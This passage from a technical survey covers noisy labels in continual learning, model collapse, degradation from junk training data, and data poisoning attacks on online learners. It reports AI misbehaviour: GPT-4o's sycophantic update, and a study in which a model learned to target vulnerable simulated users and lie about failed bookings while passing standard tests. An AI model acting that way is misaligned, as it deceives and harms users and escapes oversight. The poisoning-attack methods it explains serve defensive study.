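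| Examples | Right labels | Wrong labels | Right kept | Wrong kept | Purity before | Purity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 540 | 260 | 513 | 20 | 68% | 96% |
| Hard | 60 | 140 | 27 | 60 | 30% | 31% |
| All | 600 | 400 | 540 | 80 | 60% | 87% |

The filter has thrown away more than half of the hard examples and done almost nothing else for them. Only 27 correctly labelled ones remain, alongside 60 wrongly labelled ones. Reliable evidence matters most for these messages, since the model can probably classify the easy ones already.

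Kim and colleagues measured part of this drawback by running their filter on data with no wrong labels. Accuracy fell from 88.9% to 85.5% on the digits and from 47.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the filter favours typical examples and so covers each class less fully. A provider whose users rarely make mistakes could therefore lose accuracy by filtering.

Calculating purity requires knowing which labels are right, so a provider has to estimate it by having staff check a random sample of the buffer. If 87% of the labels are right, a sample of 200 usually gives an estimate within about five percentage points of the true figure. A sample of the whole buffer will contain few hard examples, so staff should sample those separately. Checking a sample of the rejected examples would show how many correct labels the filter is discarding.

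### Self-Purified Replay

Kim and colleagues' method, Self-Purified Replay, learns as much as possible from the images without their labels, then looks for labels that do not fit the images. It does not use the small-loss criterion.

It uses two buffers. The delayed buffer holds new examples until it is full, which on CIFAR-10 means 500 images, while the purified buffer holds the examples that pass the filter. There are also two networks, an expert that helps to filter the labels and a base network that retains what the system has learned. When the delayed buffer is full, the system works through these steps:

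1. It trains the expert on the new images without their labels. For each image it makes two altered copies, for instance by cropping it or changing the colours. Training makes the expert's internal descriptions of the two copies more alike and pushes them away from the descriptions of other images. Wrong labels cannot affect this step.
2. It takes all the images with the same recorded label, say "cat", and builds a graph in which every image is a point and every link has a weight equal to the similarity of the two descriptions.
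3. It gives each image a centrality score, which is high if the image is similar to other images with high scores. If $a_{vu}$ is the similarity of images $v$ and $u$, the scores satisfy $c_v = \frac{1}{\lambda} \sum_u a_{vu} c_u$, where $\lambda$ is a constant. A dog labelled "cat" should resemble few of the others and score low.
4. It fits two overlapping curves to the scores, one for probably right labels and one for probably wrong ones, and calculates each image's probability of belonging to the right group. To make this less sensitive to chance similarities, it repeats the calculation on five random versions of the graph, in which weak links often disappear, and averages the results.
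5. It moves images into the purified buffer according to these probabilities. When that buffer is full, the images with the lowest probabilities leave.
6. It trains the base network on the images in both buffers, again without labels, and empties the delayed buffer.

The system trains on labels only when it has to classify something. It then copies the base network, adds a final layer and trains the copy on the purified buffer. Images that failed the filter still helped train the base network, so the system wastes less data than one that deletes them.

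When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, the filter cut the share of wrong labels by 70.5%, leaving about 12% in the buffer. Two earlier detection methods cut it by 24% and 18.5%. The label-free training was essential. When the image descriptions came from a network trained with labels on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the buffer ended up with a slightly higher share of wrong labels than the incoming data.

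Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 43.9%, 43.0% and 40.0% with 20%, 40% and 60% wrong labels, compared with 19.6%, 18.5% and 16.8% for plain replay. Label-free training without the filter reached 40.1% with 20% wrong labels but only 22.4% with 60%, so the filter helped most when many labels were wrong.

The centrality score works only if the correctly labelled examples form the largest cluster among those that share a label. In the webmail example this is true even for the label "spam", since 82 of every 121 messages with that label are spam and 38 are newsletters. But the filter also has to place the newsletters in a separate cluster, which is hard for the ones that resemble spam. Kim and colleagues met a similar problem on WebVision, a collection of web images with real labelling errors. Accuracy was 48.0% without the filter and 40.0% with it. They attribute the drop to abstract categories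 such as "Spiral" and "Cinema", whose images have few common features for the filter to detect.

The method is also slow, because it trains the expert for 4,000 passes and the base network for 3,000 each time the delayed buffer fills. Millunzi and colleagues estimated that it would need over 119 hours for a single CIFAR-10 task that their own method finished in about 16 minutes. It would have to be much faster to be usable in a filter that retrains every night.

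### Keeping a varied buffer

PuriDivER, another method from 2022, addresses the loss of hard examples by balancing diversity against purity as it decides which incoming examples to keep in the buffer. At the end of each task, in a stage called consolidation, the model trains on the buffer in a way designed to tolerate the remaining wrong labels.

The compromise is delicate. Suppose the webmail buffer has room for one more newsletter. It could store the fiftieth copy of a supermarket's weekly offers, which the filter already classifies easily, or a school's first newsletter, which has a higher loss. A rule that picks the lowest loss would store the supermarket's newsletter, although the filter would learn more from the school's. But spam wrongly labelled "newsletter" also has a high loss and looks unlike the other newsletters, so a rule that gives diversity too much weight will fill the buffer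 with mislabelled messages.

PuriDivER was originally designed for models that see each example once. Millunzi and colleagues trained it for 50 passes per task on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 20% of the labels wrong, and it reached 27.5% accuracy. When they froze the buffer after the first pass, before the model had memorised the wrong labels, accuracy rose to 41.3%.

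### Forgetting as a detector

Millunzi and colleagues' own method, Alternate Experience Replay, uses the forgetting that other methods try to prevent. It relies on earlier findings that networks forget wrongly labelled examples quickly and remember difficult but correctly labelled ones for longer. This makes sense if other data supports a correct label, while a wrong label is an isolated exception that the model remembers only through repetition.

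The method alternates between two kinds of training pass over the current task:

1. In a learning pass, the model trains on new data and the replay buffer as usual. The buffer's contents do not change.
2. Before a forgetting pass, the system saves the model's weights. It then trains on new data alone. Without replay, the loss rises sharply on wrongly labelled examples in the buffer and stays low on most of the correct ones, which makes the small-loss criterion usable again.
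3. During the forgetting pass, the system updates the buffer. It rejects the 75% of each new batch with the highest loss and treats the remaining 25% as candidates for storage.
4. At the end of the pass, it restores the saved weights. The model does not keep the damage from forgetting, but the buffer keeps the improved selection.

A second rule, Asymmetric Balanced Sampling, decides which stored examples the candidates replace. It first chooses between the current task and past tasks, in proportion to how much of the buffer each occupies. Among examples from the current task, it tends to remove those with a high loss, because their labels are probably wrong. For past tasks, it tends to remove examples with a low loss instead, on the reasoning that most wrong labels have already been removed, so a high loss suggests a difficult example worth keeping.

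The risk of this reversal is that if a wrong label is still in the buffer when its own task ends, the rule will protect it as a valuable hard example. Millunzi and colleagues accept that a few will remain. Deleting one from the buffer later would not remove its effect on the weights. Methods such as ErrorEraser address that separate problem.

The method ends each task with a consolidation step. It fits two curves to the losses on the buffer and uses them to divide the examples into those whose labels are probably right and those whose labels are uncertain. For each uncertain example, it mixes the recorded label with the model's average prediction on three altered copies of the image, giving the recorded label more weight if it is more likely to be right. For example, if the recorded label is "cat" with a weight of 0.3, and the average prediction is 80% dog and 20% cat, the new label is 56%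 dog and 44% cat. The model then trains on the revised buffer.

### Results on CIFAR-100 and Food-101N

The main comparison dates from 2024 and uses CIFAR-100, divided into ten tasks, with 50 passes per task and a buffer of 2,000 images. The networks had no pretraining. For the asymmetric noise, Millunzi and colleagues changed labels only to those of related classes, such as another kind of tree. The table gives final accuracy over all classes, in per cent, averaged over five runs.

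| Method | 20% symmetric | 40% symmetric | 60% symmetric | 20% asymmetric | 40% asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replay | 25.1 | 14.6 | 8.9 | 29.4 | 18.9 |
| Replay with DivideMix | 33.3 | 22.9 | 13.6 | 37.0 | 26.1 |
| PuriDivER, adapted | 41.3 | 37.6 | 27.2 | 41.7 | 30.2 |
| Alternating method | 44.3 | 38.6 | 26.3 | 41.2 | 29.3 |
| Alternating method with consolidation | 46.1 | 40.3 | 34.8 | 43.7 | 32.6 |
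| All tasks together, no cleaning | 54.8 | 38.5 | 23.4 | 56.7 | 42.6 |

Without consolidation, the alternating method scores lower than the adapted PuriDivER at 60% symmetric noise and at both levels of asymmetric noise, but always by less than one point, which is about the size of the variation between runs. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the alternating method, because PuriDivER's results include its own consolidation step. When both methods use consolidation, the alternating method scores higher in every setting, by 7.6 points at 60% symmetric noise and by 2 to 5 points in the others.

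Millunzi and colleagues include training on all tasks together as an upper limit, since it involves no forgetting, but the alternating method with consolidation beats it at 40% and 60% symmetric noise. When that many labels are wrong at random, a developer gains more from cleaning the labels than from having all the old data. With asymmetric noise, having all the old data helps more, and at 40% the best continual method is 10 points behind joint training.

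The researchers measured how much each part of the method helped at 60% symmetric noise. They started with a version of replay whose loss reduces the bias towards new classes, which scored 11.7%. Rejecting high-loss examples before storage raised this to 20.0%, the alternating passes raised it to 24.2%, and the sampling rule raised it to 26.3%. Consolidation, the final cleaning step, added another 8.5 points. The simple check before storage and consolidation contributed most, and a provider could try both without adopting the more unusual alternating passes and sampling rule.

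The strictness of the admission check also matters. With 60% wrong labels, accuracy was 15.3% when the method admitted everything, 26.3% when it rejected 75% of each batch and 30.7% when it rejected 90%. With 40% asymmetric noise, rejecting anywhere from 60% to 90% gave nearly the same result. Millunzi and colleagues rejected 75% throughout without tuning the rate, which is realistic because a provider seldom knows the exact noise rate in its data.

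They also reported forgetting, the average drop from a task's best accuracy to its final one. At 20% symmetric noise, plain replay lost 55.9 points, the alternating method 22.9, and the alternating method with consolidation 19.0. The original PuriDivER lost 20.5, less than the alternating method alone, but its final accuracy was far lower. A model that never learned a task well has little accuracy to lose, so a low forgetting score is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

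Food-101N is a more realistic test because its errors were not added by researchers. It contains food photographs from the web in 101 classes, many with wrong labels. On a subset of about 53,000 images in five tasks, the adapted PuriDivER reached 28.6% and the alternating method 29.9%, a difference about the size of the variation between runs. A final step of ordinary training on the buffer, without the revised labels used on CIFAR-100, raised the alternating method to 34.8%, compared with 39.9% for training on all tasks together. Almost all of the advantage on these real errors therefore came from extra training on a cleaned buffer.

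### What work in 2025 and 2026 adds

All these methods depend on recognising wrong labels, and researchers have since tested that ability more carefully. In *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) compared detectors on fixed datasets. They ranked the examples by suspicion, inspected the most suspicious share, equal to the noise rate, and counted the wrong labels among the rest. If 20% of labels were wrong, they inspected the most suspicious 20%, so a perfect detector would miss none.

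No detector was best on every test, but one performed consistently well. It averages the model's predicted probabilities over all training passes and calculates the logit margin, which measures how far the model scores some other label above the recorded one. The table compares the percentage of wrong labels it missed with the percentage missed by the small-loss criterion at the end of training.

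| Data and share of wrong labels | Small loss | Averaged logit margin |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, errors spread evenly, 20% | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| CIFAR-100, each class confused with one other, 20% | 49.3 | 17.7 |
| Clothing1M, web images of clothes, 38% | 32.3 | 28.4 |
| Food-101N, 19% | 43.8 | 35.1 |

The small-loss criterion does especially badly when each class is confused with one other class. Suppose a model gives a correctly labelled but unusual photograph of an oak a probability of 0.3 for "oak" and spreads the rest thinly over 99 other classes. It gives a maple mislabelled "oak" a probability of 0.4 for "oak" and 0.55 for "maple". The loss is 1.2 on the oak and 0.9 on the maple, so the small-loss criterion would reject the oak rather than the maple. The margin correctly separates the two, because "oak" is the most probable class for the first image but not for the second.

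Even the better detector makes many mistakes on real data. Pickler and colleagues inspected as many examples as there were wrong labels, so for every wrong label they missed, they inspected a correct one. On Food-101N, 35% of the examples flagged by the averaged margin had correct labels. If a developer deleted everything flagged, the share of correct labels would rise from 81% to 92%, but 8% of the correctly labelled photographs would be lost, probably the unusual ones. Sending flagged examples to staff would avoid that loss, but staff could check only a small share of a million labels a night.

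The benchmark did not include a continual learner. Averaging over many passes suits a system that trains repeatedly on each night's data, but a system that sees each message once has no earlier passes to average. Training separate models on different parts of the data gave no consistent improvement over using a single model's predictions, which takes much less compute.

The June 2026 study by Islam and colleagues is a stronger warning, because in some cases filtering did more harm than good. The high-noise comparison below uses networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images. Their labels came from unreliable classifiers in the first row and from classifiers that saw degraded images in the other rows. The figures show percentage accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

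| Source of wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable classifiers | 48% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Reduced contrast | 47% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Random speckle | 49% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Blur like frosted glass | 65% | 41.2 | 21.4 | 29.9 |

Co-Teaching was slightly better than ordinary training when labels came from unreliable classifiers, but 16 points worse when they came from low-contrast images, at nearly the same noise rate. DivideMix's results are harder to interpret because it did worse than ordinary training even at low noise, which suggests that the set-up did not suit it.

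Speckle made the classifiers mistake many different images for frogs, so only 24% of the images labelled "frog" showed one. Because these errors followed a pattern, the network learned them early and with a low loss, rather than having to memorise them one by one as it would isolated errors. Co-Teaching therefore kept them and rejected some of the correct labels. At noise rates of about 20% or less this did not happen, and Co-Teaching generally improved on ordinary training.

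Users who mistake a shop's newsletter for spam also make errors that follow a pattern, though Islam and colleagues did not test a model that learns continually. In May 2026, a method called UFO extended continual learning with noisy labels beyond images to graphs, which are data about linked items such as accounts that write to each other.

The webmail provider should not switch on a label filter just because it did well on evenly spread noise. It can train one candidate model with the filter and one without, then compare them on the trusted test set, scoring hard newsletters separately from easy ones. If the filtered model is worse on the hard newsletters, more filtering of the same kind is unlikely to help, and the provider would do better to have its staff check the labels on hard newsletters.

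## Detecting a slow decline in data quality

Data quality can decline without an attacker. Reviewers may label carelessly, models may train on text that other models wrote, and users may sincerely reward answers that are bad for them.

### Tired and hurried labelling

Suppose the webmail provider pays reviewers to check doubtful labels. An attentive reviewer gets 5% wrong, while one in a hurry clicks without reading and is wrong half the time. If a share $h$ of the clicks are hurried, the error rate is

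$$0.05(1-h) + 0.5h = 0.05 + 0.45h$$

It reaches 8% when one click in fifteen is hurried, which could happen if the provider gave the same staff more messages to check.

Mistakes that annotators make in a hurry may well follow a pattern, although *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) describes annotators' mistakes as noise without one. If the reviewing tool offers the filter's guess as the default answer, a hurried reviewer will leave it there. Reviewers and filter then agree more often as the labels get worse, so a provider that judges quality by agreement would think it was improving. The provider can detect the decline better by measuring how quickly reviewers click and mixing in messages whose correct label it already knows.

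### Training on a model's own outputs

Suppose a mail service uses a model to suggest replies. The service generates 1,000 replies with the model, trains the next model on those alone, and repeats. A phrase that people use in one reply in 1,000 has a chance of $(1-0.001)^{1000}$, or about 37%, of not appearing in the first batch. If that happens, the next model's training data doesn't contain the phrase, and no later model can recover it from generated replies.

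This is the start of model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) divide collapse into an early stage, when rare material disappears, and a late stage, when the outputs have little variety and barely resemble the original data. They attribute it to chance omissions, models that cannot represent the data exactly, and training procedures that fit it imperfectly. They also prove that repeatedly fitting a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the previous curve eventually shrinks its spread to zero.

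Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it continue every 64-token passage, and trained the next generation on the continuations. Training on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text performed worse. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which leaves its exact size unclear. Later models tended to write more predictable text, but they also produced some passages that the first model would never have produced. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the decline was minor. That version trained for ten passes instead of five, so the longer training may explain part of the difference.

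Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers usually add new data to the old instead of replacing it. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, error on test stories rose. When the researchers kept the original stories and every later batch, error stayed level or fell. The larger amount of data does not fully explain this, because models trained on an equally large dataset of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

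A simple case shows why the original data helps. Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied a sequence of linear models, each of which supplies the answers for the next batch of training data. With $d$ input features, $T$ examples per batch and noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers, the error after $n$ generations is

$$\text{replacing: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\, n \qquad\qquad \text{accumulating: } \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2}$$

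If each generation's data replaces the old data, every generation adds the same amount of error. If the data accumulates, the batch from generation $i$ is only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its contribution to the squared error is multiplied by $1/i^2$. After ten generations, the error is 10 times that of the first model if data is replaced and 1.55 times if it accumulates. With accumulation, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of the first model, even though the share of original data falls towards zero.

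Accumulation worked less well on photographs of faces, where error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The language experiments used small models, and their "original" stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence about human writing.

Later work has mostly clarified when accumulating data is enough to prevent collapse. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) supports keeping all the original and generated data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that this works for sufficiently well-behaved models, but that others can still collapse severely. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that when generated data replaces earlier data, forgetting is slow in simple cases with many samples. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a lower bound on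 the damage that grows with the square of the number of generations, and states that even 1% real data changes this result. The bound weakens as sample size grows, so it is compatible with the slow forgetting found by Suresh et al.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that collapse generally persists in a mixture of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share becomes vanishingly small, and that larger models can suffer more. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the result as showing that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. Much of the apparent disagreement with Gerstgrasser and colleagues is about what counts as collapse. They mean error that grows without limit over generations, whereas *Strong Model Collapse* compares a mixture with the same amount of purely real data. In the linear example, ten accumulated batches leave the error at 1.55 times its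 starting level, but ten real batches would reduce it to less than a tenth of that starting level. Accumulation can therefore prevent runaway error without making generated data as useful as real data. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that keeping a fixed share of real data is sufficient to avoid runaway error but not necessary.

The webmail provider should therefore keep its original checked messages and record whether each later label came from a person or from the filter. It also needs new labels from people, because the old messages contain no examples of a fraud that appeared last month.

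### Popular but poor text

Text written by people can also make a model worse. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) continued training four language models on either "junk" or control posts from Twitter/X. The junk posts had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Each set contained about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then had the same short training in following instructions.

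The table gives results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, Meta's 8-billion-parameter model, on school science questions answered step by step, finding information in long texts, and harmful requests. For harmful requests, a higher score is worse.

| Test | Before | After control posts | After junk posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 77.2 | 72.1 | 57.2 |
| Long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 71.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 61.4 | 68.0 | 88.8 |

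The control posts did some harm too, so the effect of junk is the difference between the last two columns. The science score fell as the share of junk rose, from 71.2 with 20% junk to 69.3 with 50% and 64.1 with 80%. A provider that tests only for large drops could miss the early part of that decline.

The most common fault was answering without reasoning first, as might be expected after training on so many short posts. But length was not the only cause. When Xing and colleagues selected posts by popularity alone, the science score was 16.6 points lower after junk than after control posts, compared with 10 points when they selected by length alone. When they instead used GPT-4o-mini to classify posts by content and style, the junk did less damage, and mixing in 20% control posts restored the science score.

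Later training on clean data repaired only part of the damage. Xing and colleagues tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk data, and separately up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instruction examples helped more. The table shows how far the model's scores were from the original ones before any repair and after the most successful repair.

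| Test | Gap before repair | Gap after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 20.0 points | 17.3 points |
| Long texts | 22.9 points | 9 points |
| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 points | 17.4 points |

The damage may not be permanent. The repair data was tiny compared with the 15 trillion tokens in Llama 3's original training, and more of it might have helped. But a provider that has kept yesterday's model can return to it immediately, which is safer than relying on clean data to undo the harm.

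### Honest ratings that reward the wrong answers

Popularity can also influence a model through its reward. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account measures how much of the increase in sycophancy came from the ratings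 alone.

Even honest ratings could have this effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings make up a share $w$ of the total, the frank answer scores $0.8 - 0.2w$ and the flattering one $0.6 + 0.3w$, so training favours flattery once $w$ exceeds 40%. Every rating may truthfully record what a user liked, so a search for wrongly recorded ratings would find nothing.

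Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings used in the reward, so it probably shared their bias. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive numbers. It later called this the wrong decision.

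OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a release even when its metrics are good.

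A model can also learn to behave badly only with the users who reward it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In conversations resembling therapy, most users rewarded the model for good advice, but some rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when only 2% of users did the latter, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

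The model can learn to give these users harmful answers even when they are only 2% of users, because it can tell them apart from the rest. Doing so raises the reward it gets from them without lowering the reward it gets from the other 98%. The result resembles a backdoor triggered by a type of user, although nobody planted it. In the 2% case, standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. A random audit of 500 conversations would include only about ten with such users.

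Williams and colleagues found no reliable fix. Adding safety data did little, even at up to 75% of the training data, but it improved the benchmark scores, which could give false reassurance. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In a booking task, however, the model being trained stopped lying that a failed booking had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking. All the users were simulated, so the experiment shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often that happens in real products.

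### Auditing 500 labels

A regular audit can detect a decline that users do not report. Suppose 5% of the labels that pass the webmail provider's screening are wrong. The provider could proceed as follows:

1. Each week, draw 500 accepted labels at random. Staff classify the messages without seeing the users' labels or the filter's guesses.
2. Count the disagreements that turn out to be user errors. At the usual rate there should be about 25.
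3. Investigate if there are 40 or more, which is 8%. The difference from 5%, in standard errors, is

$$\frac{0.08-0.05}{\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/500}} \approx 3.1$$

4. Every four weeks, combine the results. Among 2,000 labels, a rise to just 6.5% is also about 3.1 standard errors.

If the true error rate is still 5%, only about three audits in a thousand will reach 40 errors by chance, so a weekly audit should raise a false alarm roughly once in seven years. But this threshold can delay detection of a real decline, because a single audit has only about an even chance of reaching 40 errors if the true rate has risen to 8%. This is another reason to combine results from several weeks.

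The calculation assumes that the provider knows the usual rate well. If the 5% comes from a single earlier audit of 500, both figures are uncertain and the difference is only 1.9 standard errors. The baseline should therefore come from many early audits and then stay fixed. If the provider compares each month only with the previous one, a rise of 0.25 percentage points a month may never raise an alarm, although it adds up to three points in a year.

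As with the replay buffer, hard or rare groups need their own samples. If a certain kind of newsletter makes up 5% of the mail and its error rate rises from 10% to 30%, the number of wrong labels found in the overall audit rises by only about five, or one standard error. For a chatbot, staff should judge the quality of the answers and count the bad ones that users rated highly, because checking whether the system recorded the ratings correctly would have missed the GPT-4o problem.

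### Drift, decline or attack

Suppose the share of a shop's messages that users report as spam rises from 10% to 30%. The shop may have started sending real spam, users may have become careless, or a competitor may be filing false reports. Let $s$ be the true share of spam, $a$ the share of spam that users wrongly accept and $b$ the share of legitimate mail that they wrongly report. The recorded share of spam is

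$$r = s(1-a) + (1-s)b$$

If users make no errors, $r$ reaches 30% when $s$ does. But $r$ also reaches 30% if $s$ stays at 10%, $a$ is zero and users wrongly report 22% of the legitimate messages. The provider observes only $r$, so it cannot tell whether the mail or the labelling has changed, or whether wrong reports come from careless users or a competitor.

Automatic drift detectors have the same difficulty. Many of them track the model's error rate or compare recent data with older data. A moderate change triggers a warning, and the system begins to store recent examples and train a new model on them. If the change grows, the system replaces the old model with the new one. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that an attacker can exploit this by sending a consistent set of false examples while the real data is stable, so that the system replaces a good model with one trained on the false examples.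 During a real change, an attacker can delay the system's adaptation by sending examples that contradict the new pattern.

Korycki and Krawczyk's detector is a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the incoming data and signals drift when the trend in its reconstruction error changes. To limit an attacker's influence, it gives extreme examples less weight in training and switches off inputs that look corrupted. They compared it with five standard detectors on twelve data streams, flipping 5% to 25% of the labels at random. All the detectors performed acceptably at 5% and 10%. At higher rates the standard ones began to fail, while the new one showed no sharp decline in accuracy even at 25%. It also did best when they inserted between 10 and 100 false patterns of 250 examples each.

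The accuracy curves are more useful than the paper's summary score, because the formula defines the score as a loss but the text treats higher values as better. Careless labelling might also produce random label flips, so this test measures resistance to noise more than the ability to recognise deliberate attacks. The method relies on attacks being a small and often periodic part of the data, while real drift becomes steadily more common. However, a patient attacker can imitate steady growth, and a real change in a rare kind of mail may stay small.

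To find the cause, the provider needs evidence from outside the stream of labels. Staff can check a sample of the shop's messages (for a disputed factual claim, they would have to consult a source). If they agree with the new reports, the mail really has changed and the filter should adapt. If they disagree, the reports are wrong, and the provider can look at who sent them. A slow decline in accuracy among many long-standing users suggests carelessness, while a group of new accounts reporting the same sender within a few days suggests an attack.

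The last distinction is the least certain, because an attacker can use old accounts and spread the reports over months. But once staff find that the reports are wrong, the provider can exclude them from training regardless of who sent them, and investigate the accounts afterwards.

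## How poisoned data damages a continual learner

A spammer with a few hundred accounts can file only so many false reports, so he will choose the ones that do the most harm to the next version of the filter. Researchers write his choice as an optimisation problem. Let $S$ be the honest training data, $S'$ the data after the attacker's changes, $w(S')$ the weights that the model learns from it, and $f$ a measure of harm. The attacker wants

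$$\max_{S'} \; f\big(w(S')\big) \quad \text{where } S' \text{ differs from } S \text{ in at most } K \text{ items}$$

The harm $f$ could be the share of all mail that the filter sorts wrongly, or the share of the spammer's own advertisements that reach the inbox. An attacker can rarely find the exact solution, because testing each candidate change means retraining the model. Published attacks use approximations, so a better attacker with the same access could do more damage than these attacks do.

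### Attacks on a stream of data

When a model learns from one example at a time, the effect of a false example also depends on when it arrives. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied simple two-class models that take a small step after each example:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \, g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the direction in which the error on example $t$, plus a small penalty for large weights, rises fastest, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step. If the developer will use only the finished model, the attacker maximises $f(w_T)$, the harm after the last example. If the model is in use throughout training, as a spam filter is, the attacker maximises the total harm, $\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(w_t)$.

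The best time to poison a stream depends on whether the attacker wants to spoil the finished model or cause harm throughout the stream, and on how quickly the learning rate falls. Wang and Chaudhuri attacked streams of 400 examples, including e-mails from a public spam collection, on which the models were over 90% accurate without the attack. When the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, changing examples near the end worked best for spoiling the finished model, and changing examples near the beginning usually worked best for causing harm throughout. When the learning rate fell quickly, the attacker concentrated on the beginning for both goals, because the step for the 400th example is then 1/400 the size of the first, compared with 1/20 under the slow schedule. Models with the fast schedule were also the most vulnerable, probably because they depend so heavily on a few early examples.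 A filter that learns quickly in its first week and slowly afterwards would have the same weakness.

Attackers who exploited the order of the data did more harm than those who ignored it or only flipped labels. But they knew the entire data stream in advance, which a spammer, for example, would not.

### When small changes add up

Suppose the webmail filter keeps a reputation score $w$ for each sender and moves it 1% of the way towards the value $z_t$ of each new report:

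$$w_{t+1} = w_t + 0.01\,(z_t - w_t)$$

If an attacker lowers every report by an amount $a$, then after $n$ reports the score is too low by $a(1 - 0.99^n)$, which is 1% of $a$ after one report, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. Random errors of the same size mostly cancel out and leave the score wrong by about 7% of $a$. If the attacker can lower only one report in ten, the error levels off at about a tenth of $a$. Once the attacker stops, the remaining error halves every 69 reports.

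Small changes in the same direction therefore add up if they keep arriving, up to a limit set by the attacker's share of the reports. The visible harm may still appear suddenly. If the filter blocks senders with a score below 0.5, a sender whose score drops from 0.9 to 0.85 still gets through, but one whose score drops from 0.53 to 0.48 is blocked.

### An attacker who cannot see the future

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, removed the attacker's foresight. Their attacker sees each item as it arrives, may alter it and then passes it to the learner. He knows how the model updates and can see its current weights, but he knows neither the coming items nor the distribution they come from. The researchers treat this as a control problem, like steering a vehicle in unpredictable wind. At each step the attacker pays a cost

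$$g_t = \lambda \, h(w_t) + c(z_t, a_t)$$

where $h$ measures how far the model is from the state he wants, $c$ measures how much he changed the honest item $z_t$ to produce the poisoned item $a_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. He tries to minimise $\sum_t \gamma^t g_t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 so that later costs count for less. He estimates future data from what he has seen, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again.

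In tests by Zhang and colleagues, an attacker who planned ahead lost little by not knowing the future data. On artificial data with two clusters, the attacker's total score, which he tried to minimize, was 3,643 if he did nothing and 3,372 if he considered only the current step. Planning ahead reduced it to 1,265, within 1% of the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew the whole stream. The tests also used ten streams of 300 items from real datasets. The attacker who planned ahead did as well as the one who knew the whole stream on all seven streams where he had enough computing time to look 80 steps ahead, and worse on the three where he could look only 20 steps ahead.

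They also prove a limit on how much an attack's total cost can rise because the attacker doesn't know the real distribution. If $\varepsilon$ is the total difference between that distribution and the attacker's estimate, and $C$ is the highest possible cost of one step, the increase is at most $\gamma C \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. With their setting of $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $9{,}900\,C\varepsilon$. But the total cost can never exceed $C/(1-\gamma)$, or $100\,C$, so the limit is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01, and the experiments are stronger evidence.

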